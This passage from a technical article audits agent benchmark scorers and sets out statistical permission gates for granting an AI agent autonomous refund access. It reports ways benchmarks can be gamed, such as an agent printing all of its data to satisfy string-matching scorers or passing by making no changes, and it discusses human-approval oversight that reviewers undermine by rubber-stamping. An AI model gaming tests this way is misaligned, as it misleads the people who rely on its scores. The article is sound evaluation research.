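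| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database, plus checks on the agent's messages | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | An LLM judge compares the answer with a list of facts | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax trees and simulated records | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | An LLM judge applies criteria that a model writes for each run | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

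The audit used one model per benchmark, so the rates could be different for others.

In one case, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306. The agent answered $708, made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. It still failed, because the scorer searched its messages for "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. (The paper files this case under retail, although flights belong to the benchmark's airline domain.)

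In another case, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a person without making the return. The target database was identical to the starting one, so the agent passed by changing nothing. An unchanged target usually means the task's author expected a refusal or a transfer, so the experts may actually have disagreed with the answer key.

Most of BFCL's scoring errors came from how it compared records. In a sample of 50 conversations, 20 of the 25 failures came from a mismatch between the simulated records and the expected ones. In some of these, the agent had left out an action, but in others the records differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

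On τ²-bench, the experts disagreed with the scorer in 9.8% of cases, finding eight false fails and three false passes. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, the official count of successes was five too low, which made the score too low by 4.5 percentage points rather than 9.8.

### Verdicts that change between runs

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same set-up. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task had independently had a 69.4% chance of passing in each run, the standard deviation would have been 4.7 points, and 23 runs would typically have spanned about 18 points. So either very few tasks had a stable result, or something affected many tasks in the same run.

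The judge is one source of this variation. In every run, a language model writes new criteria for each task from the task's text, and the judge applies them afresh, so identical work can be judged by stricter criteria the second time. Each task also has human-written steps, but the software uses them only if the model fails to produce criteria. The agent also ran again each time and may have done better work in some runs than in others. Separating these two sources would require scoring the same saved runs repeatedly.

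Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested MCP-Atlas's judge on fixed inputs. When the judge scored the same text twice at temperature zero, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases. Its instructions set a tolerance of 5% for numbers, but it rejected values 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values 6% off on 40. An ordinary program would have made none of those numerical errors.

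As a remedy, Vaghasiya and colleagues propose letting programs check everything they can and using a judge only for the rest. For the double charge, a program would check whether the records contain exactly one new refund of €40 on order A1047. If not, the run fails, and no judge can overturn that. Otherwise, a judge decides whether the agent explained the refund properly.

They built this method into their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and tested six models on 70 tasks. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and all 19 disagreements were false fails. That compares well with the four audited benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models were different, so the method may not explain the improvement. The absence of false passes is also limited evidence, because only 55 of the 420 runs were real failures, 29 of them by one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B. Even if those 55 were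 independent, a scorer that passed 3% of failed runs would have about a 19% chance of passing none of them.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Sometimes the scorer works as intended, but the task is wrong. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known issues in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require actions that the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that can't be cancelled. Some requests are ambiguous, and some are impossible to carry out because they refer to dates already past.

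The 13 agents on each page average 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 clean ones, so most attempts at the faulty tasks must have been scored as failures. Some of those agents may also have failed corrected versions of these tasks, but a shop that read only the 44% figure would underestimate what the agents can do.

Faulty tasks can also produce passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that answers every τ-bench request by printing all the data it has. The agent changes no records, and its output contains any fact the scorer searches for. It scored 9.6% on the retail tasks and 40% on the airline tasks, where it beat GPT-4o's 2024 result.

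Sierra has since fixed many of these errors. Barres and colleagues list more than 75 fixes for τ³-bench, which removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected impossible requirements. Many of the fixes came from outside Sierra, including from an audit by Amazon and corrections by Anthropic. Airline and retail scores from before March 2026 may therefore be based on a different answer key.

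A pass also means little if the agent has already seen the answer. Princeton's researchers ran τ-bench with its official "few-shot" agent, which puts worked examples in the model's prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an automated search of the logs found test tasks among those examples. The final scores alone would not have revealed this. The researchers removed the agent's results in December 2025, according to the changelog on *TAU-bench Airline*.

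The leak didn't visibly raise every model's score. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, compared the withdrawn runs with those of an agent that had no examples, on the 41 tasks that need the database. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the leaked examples and 29% without, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46% with them and 49% without. The two agents may also differ in other ways. Still, an evaluator can't rule out a leak just because one model's scores look ordinary. For the shop, the safe rule is never to use the same case as both an example in the agent's prompt and a later test.

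### Faults in the software around the scorer

Liu found that τ-bench recorded ungraded runs as failures, whatever the task. The benchmark computes a score only when a conversation formally ends. Princeton's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped, which didn't count as an ending, so the scorer graded only 51% of its runs. An agent built for the benchmark had 98% of its runs graded and scored 13 points higher.

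When Liu used the logs to score the missing runs, the gap closed, and the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking up information, where the scorer passes any run that doesn't change the database. On tasks that require changing records, the rate rose from 28% to 33%. Showing the share of runs graded on the leaderboard would have revealed the error immediately.

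Logs can also be wrong. To find the correct final state, τ-bench's scorer makes the reference calls in the same simulated environment that the agent used, and the software added those calls to the agent's record. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no calls, but the record showed the whole correct sequence. A search for skipped calls would have found nothing missing in those 58 runs. The shop's log should therefore show whether the agent, the simulated user or the scorer made each call.

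A simulated tool may also return a false report of what it did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark whose tool returns a success message each time the agent requests a change to a record, although by design the tool changes nothing. The scorer treats that message as evidence, so a pass shows only that the agent sent the right request.

### Rankings and thresholds

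Faulty tasks don't necessarily change which agent comes first. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives agents command-line tasks and tests the state they leave the computer in. The benchmark had gone through human review and attempts to cheat it before its release, but 28 of its 89 tasks needed repairs. In 57% of these, the instructions and the tests didn't match. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the task allowed too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

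The researchers then ran 19 agents on the old and the repaired versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 means the same order. According to their fitted line, an agent that scored 60% before the repairs would score about 64.5% after them. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported a largest gain of 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50% accounted for almost two thirds of the change on the repaired tasks. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, and some repairs lowered pass rates because they removed false passes.

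A high correlation is easier to get when the agents differ widely, as these 19 did. A company usually compares two or three similar agents, so a shift of three places in the ranking could change which one it chooses. Liu's results are less reassuring. He rescored 800 older airline runs with the criteria from Sierra's March 2026 release, which had substantively changed 14 of the 50 tasks. The new criteria reversed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

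An organization deciding whether to grant an agent autonomous access needs to know whether the agent succeeds often enough. An error that affects all agents equally can lead to the wrong decision, even though it leaves their ranking intact. Suppose three agents score 84%, 88% and 91%, and the organization requires 90%. If faulty tasks lowered each score by six points, all three agents should pass, but only one does. If false passes raised each score by six points, none should pass, but the organization admits an agent whose true rate is 85%.

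### Correcting a score

If the shop knows how often its scorer makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the score. Let $t$ be the true success rate, $f_p$ the share of failed runs that the scorer accepts, and $f_f$ the share of successful runs that it rejects. The observed pass rate $o$ then consists of the successes that the scorer accepts and the failures that it also accepts:

$$o = t\,(1 - f_f) + (1 - t)\,f_p$$

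Solving for $t$ gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$t = \frac{o - f_p}{1 - f_p - f_f}$$

Suppose the scorer passes 95% of an agent's runs, and it accepts 20% of failed runs but never rejects a successful one. The true success rate is $(0.95 - 0.20)/0.80$, or 93.75%. In 1,600 runs, that would mean 1,500 successes and 100 failures. The scorer accepts 20 of the failures, so it reports 1,520 passes, which is 95%.

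The scorer passes 20% of failures, but the agent rarely fails, so the correction only raises the failure rate from 5% to 6.25%. The shop would still get a quarter more bad refunds than it expected. The 20% is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are actually failures, which here is only 20 in 1,520, or 1.3%.

| Observed pass rate | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Corrected rate |
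|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 0% | 93.75% |
| 95% | 50% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 0% | 3% | 97.9% |
| 95% | 20% | 3% | 97.4% |

False fails matter a great deal for a good agent, because nearly all its runs are successes that the scorer could wrongly reject. If the shop believes its scorer rejects 3% of good runs when it rejects none, it will estimate a success rate of 97.4% for an agent whose true success rate is 93.75%.

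The two error rates are themselves estimates from runs that people have checked by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. With $n$ tests, $m_0$ hand-checked failures and $m_1$ hand-checked successes, it is approximately:

$$\operatorname{Var}(t) \approx \frac{\dfrac{o(1-o)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{f_p(1-f_p)}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{f_f(1-f_f)}{m_1}}{(1 - f_p - f_f)^2}$$

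Suppose 380 of 400 tests pass. In the hand-checked set, the scorer accepted 5 of 25 failed runs and rejected none of 100 successful ones. The corrected rate is again 93.75%. With a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues add for rates near 0 or 1, the 95% interval runs from about 90% to 98%. If the shop treated the two error rates as exact, it would get an interval of about 91% to 96%, which is too narrow.

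*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a poor scorer makes the correction unreliable. If the scorer wrongly accepts 45% of failures and wrongly rejects 45% of successes, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point change in the observed score moves the corrected score by ten points. In that case the shop needs a better scorer, because further calculation won't help.

Error rates measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. Tool-Veritas rejected 19 of the 365 runs that the experts considered successful, or 5.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 66 of its 70 tasks, so correcting for that average would raise its score from 94.3% to 99.5%. But the experts agreed with all 70 of Tool-Veritas's verdicts on Claude's runs, so 94.3% was already right. For GPT-4o mini, the same correction gives 87.4%, but the experts' figure was 91.4%. The shop should therefore check runs by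 the agent it intends to use.

### Why people must check passes as well as failures

Developers naturally read failures first because they want to fix them. Reading only failures can reveal correct runs that were marked as failures, but not incorrect runs that were marked as passes, so any corrections can only raise the score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, says it can't estimate how many passes were wrong.

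Suppose again that the agent passes 380 of 400 tests. The shop's staff read all 20 failures and find that four were really successes. If they stop there, the score rises from 95% to 96%. They then read 100 passes chosen at random and find that two were really failures. The best estimate of the true rate is now:

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.941$$

So the agent's true rate is about 94%, lower than the original score. This estimate comes directly from the audit, and the correction formula gives the same result with the error rates that the audit implies. The audit also suggests that the scorer missed about a third of the agent's failures, although 98% of its passes were right. Two of the 100 audited passes were wrong, which suggests about eight wrong passes among all 380, while the scorer caught 16 real failures.

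Two errors in 100 passes give only a rough estimate of the share of passes that are wrong. That share could plausibly be as high as 7%, and the agent's true rate would then be about 89%. Reading more passes narrows the range. Reading 120 runs takes about 22 hours at the pace of the experts who audited the four benchmarks.

The need is greatest when a scorer reports no failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them found 23 separate defects. No formula could have recovered the true rate, because when a scorer accepts everything, $f_p$ is 1 and $f_f$ is 0, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

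In 125 of 220 conversations, the ordering agent's LLM judge wrote a note about a suspected fault, most often about how the agent handled the customer's confirmation. None of these notes led to a failing score, because the automatic check covered only crashes, missing replies and breaches of a few fixed rules. A shop could have the same problem if its judge records an unconfirmed refund as a comment and its scorer checks only the final database.

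A good agent rarely fails, so the shop may not find enough real failures to measure $f_p$. It can add some by making wrong runs on purpose. Zhang, Bai and colleagues did this for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, by leaving out a required step or slightly changing an argument. On 89 tasks, the scorer caught all of these runs and also failed an agent that did nothing. On 33, it failed the agent that did nothing but caught only 53% of these runs on average. On the other 24, the agent that did nothing passed the database check.

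For the double charge, the shop could test its scorer on faulty runs that refund €80, refund both payments, refund without confirmation, or open a stranger's order. Any run that passes points to a missing check, which the shop can add before it tests the agent. The share of these runs that pass is not a substitute for $f_p$, because the agent may make mistakes that nobody thought to write down.

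## Setting a threshold for autonomous access

A success rate doesn't tell the shop whether to let its agent send refunds alone. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time may be good enough to add notes to an order but too unreliable to pay out money. The shop needs a permission gate, with rules that it writes down before the test. Building one takes six steps:

1. Fix the exact configuration.
2. Sort the tools by how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it.
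3. Set a tolerable failure rate for each group of tools.
4. List the actions the agent must never take, and make each one a separate condition.
5. Run the agent on a qualification set, which contains cases that nobody used while building it.
6. Grant access, refuse it, or grant it with human approval.

### The configuration and the tools

Each access decision applies to one configuration of the agent, so an agent that can only read orders needs a separate decision before it gets permission to send refunds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes a standard record of what a bank's agent may do and how well the evidence supports it. The record lists the model and its version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the environment, the accountable owner, and when these details applied. For the shop's agent, it would also include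 the prompt, the schemas and any automatic retries.

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. The classes range from reading records to changing access permissions and creating more agents. They classify an internal note as reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse, and a payment as irreversible.

A call's risk group can depend on its arguments as well as the tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk tiers to calls together with their arguments, because the same tool can delete a few filtered records or all of them. The shop can put refunds of up to €50 in one group and larger ones in another. Requiring approval for a refund doesn't move it into a safer group because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, reversibility is a property of the action, while the approval requirement is a design choice.

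### From expected loss to a threshold

The expected monthly loss from a group of tools is the number of calls, $n$, times the failure rate, $q$, times the average cost of a failure, $k$. If the shop can tolerate a loss of $B$, the highest failure rate it can accept is:

$$q_{\max} = \frac{B}{n\,k}$$

With invented but plausible figures, the shop's table might look like this:

| Group | Calls per month | Cost of an error | Tolerable loss per month | Tolerable failure rate |
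|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the customer's own records | 10,000 | €0.10 | €100 | 10% |
| Reversible changes, such as holding a delivery | 1,000 | €2 | €100 | 5% |
| Refunds up to €50 | 500 | €40 | €200 | 1% |
| Refunds over €50 | 20 | €300 | €30 | 0.5% |

The failure rate for refunds has to come from complete runs, because an `issue_refund` call can fit the earlier results and still pay the wrong customer.

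The last row shows where testing becomes impractical. The shop needs 598 cases without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. At 20 large refunds a month, collecting that many real cases would take about two and a half years. Until then, a person should approve the large refunds.

### Forbidden actions

Some errors should block access however well the agent does otherwise. Hsu and colleagues call such conditions floors, and an agent that fails one doesn't qualify even if its average performance is high. The shop's list might include:

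- refunding another customer's payment
- refunding more than the customer paid
- issuing a refund without the customer's confirmation
- opening an order that belongs to someone else

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) gives a real example of such an error. An anti-money-laundering agent ran at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where it worked on real cases but nobody acted on its output. It handled 27 new-customer cases correctly, but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list because a rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank is legally liable for a missed match, so the 27 correct cases don't make up for the two misses.

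Even 200 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 1.5%, so the shop should make forbidden actions impossible where it can. For instance, its payment software can reject any refund for a payment that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer. Hsu and colleagues recommend the same approach for platforms on which banks build many agents, saying that forbidden actions should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy".

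The test should then count blocked attempts separately from violations that went through. A blocked attempt does the shop no harm, but it shows that only the block prevented it. Software may not be able to check some conditions, such as whether "fine, whatever" counts as a customer's confirmation. For those, a single violation in the test should be enough to withhold autonomous access.

### Why the lower bound must clear the threshold

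For reversible changes, the shop tolerates a 5% failure rate, so the agent must succeed at least 95% of the time. The shop tests it on 200 cases. If 190 successes (95%) were enough for access, an agent with a true success rate of only 94% would still pass about a third of the time.

The shop should therefore compare the threshold with the lower confidence bound, the lowest true success rate still compatible with the result. For $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the one-sided 95% bound is the rate $p_L$ at which a result this good or better has a 5% chance:

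$$\sum_{i=s}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It gives the following results for 200 cases:

| Successes | Observed rate | Chance that an agent at exactly 95% does this well | Lower bound | Clears 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 98.0% | 2.6% | 95.5% | yes |
| 195 | 97.5% | 6.2% | 94.8% | no |
| 190 | 95.0% | 58% | 91.7% | no |

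An agent needs at least 196 successes in 200 cases to pass. The observed rate alone isn't enough to decide, because 49 successes in 50 cases is also 98%, but the lower bound is then only about 91%. If the shop has corrected the score for its scorer's mistakes, the bound must also include the uncertainty in that correction.

### Wrong grants and wrong refusals

A strict gate keeps out bad agents, but it also refuses some good ones. The table shows how often agents of different quality would pass with 200 cases and with 400, where the same calculation requires 388 successes:

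| True success rate | Passes with 196 of 200 | Passes with 388 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 97% | 28% | 58% |
| 98% | 63% | 94% |
| 99% | 95% | over 99% |

An agent that succeeds 98% of the time is good enough for this group, but it fails the smaller test more than a third of the time. Doubling the number of cases prevents most of these wrong refusals without passing many more bad agents. Lowering the confidence level also reduces wrong refusals, but it passes more bad agents. At 90% confidence, for example, 195 successes would be enough.

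The problem is worse for small refunds, where the threshold is 99%. An agent that fails only 0.5% of the time, half the tolerable rate, would have a 22% chance of passing a 299-case test that allows no failures, and a 39% chance of passing a 628-case test that allows two.

How much confidence the shop should require depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose checking a refund takes about €1 of a person's time. If the shop wrongly refuses a good agent, someone has to check all 500 small refunds, which costs €500 a month. If it wrongly grants access to an agent that fails 3% of the time instead of 1%, it loses 500 × 0.02 × €40, or €400 a month more than it planned for. Neither mistake is clearly worse, so the usual 95% is reasonable here but not necessary. The shop should require more confidence when an error could cost thousands of euros.

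Testing several groups also raises the chance of wrongly granting access. With three groups, each tested at 95% confidence, the probability of wrongly granting access for at least one could be as high as 15%.

### Why nobody may tune on the qualification set

Suppose the agent gets 193 of 200 test cases right. The team reads the seven failures, adds a sentence to the prompt for each, and runs the same 200 cases again. The agent now gets 199 right. The new score is weak evidence of how the agent will do with new customers, because the team wrote the added sentences to fix failures on these same cases.

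Repeated attempts raise the chance of a wrong grant even if nobody reads the failures. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% has a 2.6% chance of passing. If a team tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. Testing the versions on the same cases makes their results related, which usually lowers this figure but does not remove the problem. The 5% limit on wrong grants applies only to one attempt with one finished configuration.

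*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates development cases from qualification cases. The team makes every choice using the development cases, freezes the result, and only then looks at the qualification cases. An agent that fails stays unqualified, and any change made after seeing the results requires a fresh qualification set. The shop can set aside several batches of past complaints so that a second attempt doesn't have to wait for new complaints.

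### Granting access with approval

After the test, the shop can use three outcomes:

- It grants access if the agent took no forbidden action and the lower bound clears the threshold.
- It refuses if the agent took a forbidden action, or if even the upper bound is below the threshold.
- Otherwise it grants access with approval, so the agent can look up orders and payments freely but must stop before each write action until a person agrees.

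With the 95% threshold and 200 cases, a model gets autonomous access if it succeeds on 196 or more, access with approval if it succeeds on 185 to 195, and no access if it succeeds on 184 or fewer.

The approval requirement helps only if reviewers read what they approve. Hsu and colleagues classify an agent by its approval log. If reviewers accept everything within seconds and never edit or reject a proposal, the agent is in practice working alone, whatever the settings require. To measure how closely reviewers check, Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Software stops the action if someone approves it. The shop could insert a refund of €80 for the customer who is owed €40.

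### READY: measuring the agent and its reviewers together

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is the framework that Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI released in September 2026. It measures the agent and its reviewers as one system. The agent finishes a task and gives some signal of how likely it is to be right, such as a stated confidence. The company accepts results at or above a cutoff and sends the others to a person. The reliability of the whole system is:

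$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

Here $c$ is the share of cases accepted without review, $a$ is the success rate among those, and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. Suppose the shop accepts 70% of small refunds without review, 99.5% of those are right, and reviewers get the rest right 98% of the time. Then $R$ is 0.7 × 0.995 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 99.05%, just above the 99% target. If the reviewers were right only 95% of the time, $R$ would fall to 98.15%, and the system would miss the target because of the reviewers' errors.

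The average cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review times the share of cases reviewed. The company therefore looks for the cutoff that sends the fewest cases to people while meeting the target. It chooses the cutoff using development cases, then uses the qualification set to check whether the lower bound for $R$ meets the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on a medical task. The agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes, answer no, or give one of two verdicts for cases that the record doesn't settle. They ran sixteen systems, each a model with its harness, on all 750 cases, using half the cases to choose the cutoffs and the other half for qualification.

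The target was 76%. A cutoff that only just reaches the target on development cases has often done so by luck, so the researchers chose cutoffs that reached 81% there. The margin made a large difference. Over a range of targets, 95% of the chosen policies qualified with it and only 46% without it. These are five of the results for the 76% target:

| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
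|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | no value is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Of the cases accepted without review, Sonnet got about 84% right and GPT-5.4 about 78%.

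GLM-5.2 didn't qualify because the lower bound on its reliability was well below the target, even though its estimated reliability was above it. The researchers calculate that a larger margin would have let it qualify by raising its share of reviewed cases to 32%. But they used the qualification cases to work this out, so under their own rule the new cutoff would have to be tested on new cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because people reviewed every case. Its confidence took just five values, and none gave a usable cutoff.

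The share of cases sent to review at a single target can mislead for a similar reason. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was correct, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest available cutoff gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above the target. Overshooting the target doesn't explain the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.4, because Sonnet reached a higher reliability with less review.

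### What READY assumes

No clinician reviewed the cases that the systems sent to people. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. For GPT-5.4, the reviewed cases contribute 35 of the 82.8 percentage points, so it would no longer qualify if reviewers were right only 80% of the time, while Sonnet still would. Reviewers may well do worse than 90%, since cases where an agent has low confidence are probably harder for people too.

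The assumption also limits overall accuracy. With reviewers right 90% of the time and agents less accurate than that on the cases they kept, no system could exceed 90% overall. To reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. A shop that wants 99% of its refunds to be right needs reviewers who are nearly that accurate, and it should measure their accuracy before relying on them. The last column of the table replaces an unknown with a requirement that the shop can check.

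READY scores whole tasks rather than individual calls, and in the clinical study the review came after the agent had finished. That works for an audit report, which a clinician can correct, but not for a refund that has already gone out, so the shop has to put the review before `issue_refund`. Because that is the last of the task's three calls, the shop can still use most of the method. It can let the agent look up the order and payments, record the proposed refund instead of sending it, and try several cutoffs on the saved proposals.

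In a longer task with write actions in the middle, each approval or rejection changes what the agent does next. The shop therefore can't use saved runs to tell how a different cutoff would have worked, and has to run the agent again for each policy it considers. Chatrath and colleagues describe how to do this but leave large-scale tests to future work.

A better signal than stated confidence would also help. In the clinical study, the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was between 56% and 71% for all 16 systems, and guessing would give 50%. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a small open model reads the same conversation and schema as the agent, plus a single proposed call, and scores how likely that call is to be right. Its scores ranked correct and incorrect actions better than either of the two other methods tested for agents whose internal probabilities are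 hidden. After testing such a score on its own cases, the shop could use it to decide which refunds a person checks.

### Two gates with three outcomes

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a deployment gate that uses a confidence interval for the agent's success rate. The gate deploys the agent if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and blocks it if the whole interval is below. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive" and a person decides. In the paper's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The result is inconclusive after 50 runs, when the interval is about 79% to 96%, and still inconclusive after 100 runs, when it is about 83% to 95%. After 200 runs the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

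The gate also requires a minimum level of overall coverage, which includes tool coverage, the share of its tools that the agent called during testing. An agent that called three of its ten tools has a tool coverage of 30%. If overall coverage is too low, a person decides whether to grant autonomous access, even if every test passed.

Bhardwaj designed AgentAssay mainly to detect whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one, which limits its use for deciding whether to grant access for the first time. Each test in his procedure for the gate compares the new version with an earlier one, so an agent that has always refunded the wrong payment 10% of the time could pass. The shop would have to compare the agent with a fixed threshold instead. It would also need more than 30 runs per scenario, the limit he recommends for routine use, because even 30 successes in 30 runs can't establish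 a success rate of 95%.

AgentAssay also has a sequential test, which fixes the stopping rule in advance so that the tester can check the results after every run and stop early. A pass doesn't establish that the agent meets the target. With a target of 90% and a margin of ten points, the test limits the chance of passing an agent whose true rate is 80% or lower, but an agent at 85% could pass much more often. A team that wants to rule out rates below 95% should use 95% as the lower value, in place of 80%, and expect to run more tests.

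Tuan and Sanyal's simulation gate, published in June 2026, uses fixed percentages. An agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated scenarios is "approved". Between 80% and 95%, the verdict is "conditional", and a person with the right authority must approve the deployment. Below 80%, the gate blocks it. The gate uses the raw pass rate without a confidence interval, so the thresholds are the same however many scenarios the agent is tested on. Each test suite in their study had 30 scenarios. With that many, an agent whose true success rate is 90% has an 18% chance of an "approved" verdict.

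The three methods would treat the same 200 results as follows, with a threshold of 95% for the shop and AgentAssay:

| Successes in 200 | The shop's gate | AgentAssay | Simulation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | grant | deploy | approved |
| 196 | grant | manual review | approved |
| 190 | grant with approval | manual review | approved |
| 180 | refuse | block | conditional |
| 155 | refuse | block | rejected |

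The shop and AgentAssay differ at 196 successes because AgentAssay's 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, while the shop's bound leaves all 5% at one end. This is a reason to choose the method, as well as the threshold, before the test. The simulation gate is more lenient. It approves an agent with 190 successes, even though the agent's true success rate could easily be 92%.

Tuan and Sanyal require stricter thresholds for agents with more autonomy, but their implementation has a single pair, 95% and 80%. They call the thresholds "engineering inputs", so whoever builds the gate has to choose them. The gate's definition doesn't tie either number to the consequences of an error. AgentAssay leaves the threshold to the user as well.

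The gate is a proposed design. The paper's experiment tested how well four methods generate scenarios, but did not test whether agents that pass the gate go on to work reliably. The gate requires the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but the best of the four methods covered 48.3% of a list of 125 requirements.

### Official guidance

Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, IMDA, has published official guidance specifically for AI agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to test whether an agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. It also advises them to require human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments. But it sets no pass rate and leaves organisations to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The responsible ministry's announcement,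 MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, adds that IMDA is developing guidelines for testing agents, which may be more specific.

Hsu, who once led a US bank regulator, and his colleagues report a similar gap in other rules and guidance. They say the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, contains no metric or threshold for an agent's reliability. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and robustness for high-risk systems but includes no measure of how reliably a deployed agent works. US bank regulators left agents out of the new guidance on model risk that they issued in April 2026. The group's own draft doesn't set a number either. It requires institutions to set their minimum results before testing and leaves the choice of controls to them and their supervisors.

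Under IMDA's advice, the shop would approve every refund, however well the agent does in tests. That is safer while the shop has little evidence. Once it has a few hundred cases without an error, requiring approval for a €10 refund may cost more than the errors it prevents, and IMDA acknowledges in its framework that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale. IMDA also mentions requiring approval only above a predefined amount, which is how the shop's €50 limit works.

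### Is any threshold arbitrary?

One objection is that the line between 195 and 196 successes is arbitrary. The two agents are almost certainly about equally good, but only one is allowed to work alone. The costs behind the threshold are also estimates. If a wrong refund costs the shop €80 instead of €40, because some customers complain or leave, the tolerable failure rate for small refunds falls from 1% to 0.5%.

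The usual reply is that a shop that sets no explicit threshold still has one in practice. It accepts any failure rate if it lets the agent send refunds untested, and it rules out every agent, however reliable, if it checks every refund forever. People can at least dispute a threshold that is written down.

This reply shows that the shop can't avoid choosing a threshold, but it doesn't justify any particular one. Comparing costs can help. If a check costs €1 and catches every error, and a wrong refund costs €40, checking is worth the money only when the failure rate is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors, the break-even point rises to about 3.1%. The shop's limit of 1% is stricter than either figure, which makes sense if it also wants to protect its customers' trust. A limit of 10% or 0.01% would be hard to defend on these numbers.

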